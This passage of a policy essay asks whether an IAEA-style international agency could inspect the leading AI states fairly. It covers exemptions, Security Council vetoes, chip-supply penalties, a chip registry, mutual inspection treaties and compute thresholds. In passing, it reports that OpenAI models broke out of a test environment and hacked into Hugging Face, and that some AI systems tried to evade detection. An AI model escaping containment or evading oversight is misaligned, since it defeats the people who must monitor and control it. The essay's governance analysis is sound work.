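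In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roytburg notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported safety incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so an agency that exempted the leading states could not have treated any of these incidents as a breach. If it exempted only the United States and China, its inspectors could still cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the 2025 estimate.

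A partial exemption could be almost as damaging as a full one if it let the leading AI states withhold military systems from inspection, as the nuclear-weapon states withhold military sites. A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs is usually separate from one that generates electricity, but soldiers and office workers can use the same AI model. A defence contract might therefore be enough to exempt a company's best model from inspection.

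Governments would also have to decide who counted as a leader. If they used a cut-off date, as the NPT does, and announced it in advance, countries and companies would have a reason to race to qualify.

An agency that could inspect only countries behind the leaders in AI would still have some use. Its inspectors could check whether smaller countries guarded their data centres or let dangerous models leak, which matters because a terrorist group does not need the world's best model to do serious harm. These checks would address part of the misuse problem but do very little about loss of control.

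### Vetoes, chips and the final step

Suppose the United States joined without an exemption, and inspectors reported that an American company had trained a model above an agreed limit. The AI agency's board could find a violation by majority vote, as the IAEA Board did with Iran. If it then asked the Security Council for sanctions, the United States could veto them. China could do the same for a Chinese company. A violator in Kenya or Brazil would need a permanent member to veto sanctions on its behalf.

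Belfield's plan avoids the Council by making the loss of chip supplies the penalty. He points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country cut off from these companies would struggle to train a frontier model.

But the penalty would fall unevenly. American companies design the leading AI chips, and American export controls already restrict who may buy many of them, so other members could not easily use the penalty against the United States. It would also become less effective against China as Chinese factories improve. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. One group of governments would then develop the most advanced AI, control the chips and supply the agency's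 founding members. China would have good reason to doubt that such an agency could judge it fairly.

In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to hand nuclear technology to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. In a study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it did so because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI scheme that does the same.

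### The chief and the informants

Governments would fight over who heads an AI agency at least as hard as they have over the IAEA's Director General. The head would have to decide, without precedents, when an unexplained training run had become a violation. If appointment required two-thirds of the board, the American camp and the developing countries could probably block each other's candidates, as they did at the IAEA in 1981. That contest ended with Hans Blix's appointment, so a deadlock need not end badly. A Security Council veto over the appointment, as with the UN Secretary-General, would give the leading states far more leverage over the head.

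An agency would also need outside help to find undeclared data centres, and few countries have the satellites and spies to look for them. Inspectors would learn most about states whose enemies had good intelligence services, as happened with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. A country that both leading powers trusted might attract little attention.

Commercial records could reduce this bias. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity and tracks its owner, with random audits to check that the chips are where they should be. Inspectors would then start from sales data instead of a rival's tip. But the registry would only be even-handed if it covered all countries equally well. If American manufacturers reported all their sales and Chinese ones did not, the agency would know much more about American data centres than Chinese ones.

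### Would it follow great-power priorities?

One reason to expect an AI agency to apply its rules unevenly is that the United States and China would have as much influence over the drafting of an AI treaty as the two superpowers had over the NPT, since neither would join one it disliked. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a "club" of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries. Governments have long made the same complaint about the nuclear system.

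Great-power control of the votes is less likely. The IAEA Board has criticised Russia repeatedly and reported Iran over Russian and Chinese objections. The United States has already lost a vote on AI in the General Assembly, which approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

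The allies risked little in that vote, because the panel only writes reports. A government that relies on American troops, chips or cloud services would find it much harder to vote that an American company had broken the rules. Even if the board did find a violation, the United States could withhold money, refuse entry to inspectors or leave the agency. The agency might therefore criticise great powers about as readily as other states, but enforce its rules only against weaker ones.

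### Rules that bind every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty need not exempt the great powers. It bans chemical weapons for all of its 193 parties, and the United States and Russia had to declare and destroy the largest stockpiles under inspection. Any party may request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, which has no right to refuse. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the convention's inspectorate until 2018, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before and must now do so for AI. They want governments to draw on experience like the convention's.

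The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves some seats on its 41-member executive council for countries with large chemical industries. A treaty can therefore give some members lasting seats and still hold all members to the same obligations, which matter more. A government with a permanent seat on an AI board would do less harm if its own data centres were also open to the board's inspectors.

Equal rules have not produced equal enforcement, though. The 1998 US law implementing the convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. No country has requested a challenge inspection. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the inspectorate confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but had no mandate to name a culprit. Western governments sanctioned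 Russia, but the Security Council did not. In 2023, the other parties voted Russia off the executive council.

A ban on AI would also require governments to give up more than the ban on chemical weapons did. By the 1990s most armed forces saw little use for chemical weapons, whereas both leading powers expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength, so a total ban is hard to imagine. Common limits, such as a test that every developer must pass before training a larger model, would require governments to give up less and could still apply to everyone.

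### Rivals that inspect each other

The two leaders could also check each other without waiting for a global agency. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could decide for itself whether the other had violated the treaty and could respond by leaving it, without needing a board's finding or facing a veto. Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's facilities through a joint agency since the early 1990s.

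The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement along these lines in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and verified their use. Unlike the NPT, the agreement would place the heaviest obligations on the leading states. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

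Mutual inspection depends on both sides wanting it. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, finds that rivals need considerable trust to cooperate on complex safety technology, because each risks revealing secrets.

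Smaller countries would also have reason to worry about a deal between the United States and China, the leaders in AI, because the two might use it to keep everyone else behind rather than to restrain each other. A bilateral treaty would be fairest if it gave an agency with more member countries access to the inspectors' results.

### The IAEA's record as a defence

Some inequality may be worth accepting. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s, and nearly all the others accept inspections under a treaty that openly favours five states. The IAEA is not the only reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded countries such as Japan and West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons. But if governments had insisted on equal treatment, there would probably have been no treaty.

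This argument defends the IAEA well but only weakly supports copying it for AI. The nuclear bargain worked because the treaty most needed restraint from the followers. Promises of technology helped to secure that restraint, and Belfield and O'Keefe propose offering followers similar benefits from AI. But that bargain gives the leaders no reason to slow down. The agency's supporters would gain more from a weak inspection regime that covered the United States and China than from a strict one that covered everyone else.

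### Can anyone inspect AI?

Many critics think the nuclear analogy fails for reasons other than fairness. Hatz lists their reasons: AI has uses across the economy, private companies do much of the research, the technology changes quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its risks. Software is also hard to detect. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of AI is so difficult to control.

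Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a site leaves a shortfall in its inventory. A thief can copy a trained AI model and leave the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft. Tests of AI systems are also less dependable than tests of nuclear material. A laboratory that analyses the same uranium sample twice can expect the same result, but Bengio told the Security Council that some AI systems had tried to evade detection.

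Belfield proposes inspecting the hardware. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of today's leading chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip didn't respond in time, it might be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn nothing about the work itself.

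Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many small sites. Some of this has already happened. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a common regulatory threshold when Belfield wrote, would take a tenth as many operations a little over two years later. The IAEA has used the same measure for a bomb's worth of uranium for decades, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and its members would have to agree each time.

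Counting chips is therefore feasible, at least for the largest projects, but judging what a model can do is much harder. A limit on computing power would also leave a board little room for favoritism, because a company either exceeded the limit or did not. If the rule were that a model must be "acceptably safe", the board would have at least as much discretion as the IAEA Board has in deciding what counts as "non-compliance", and governments would have the same reasons to use it to protect their allies.
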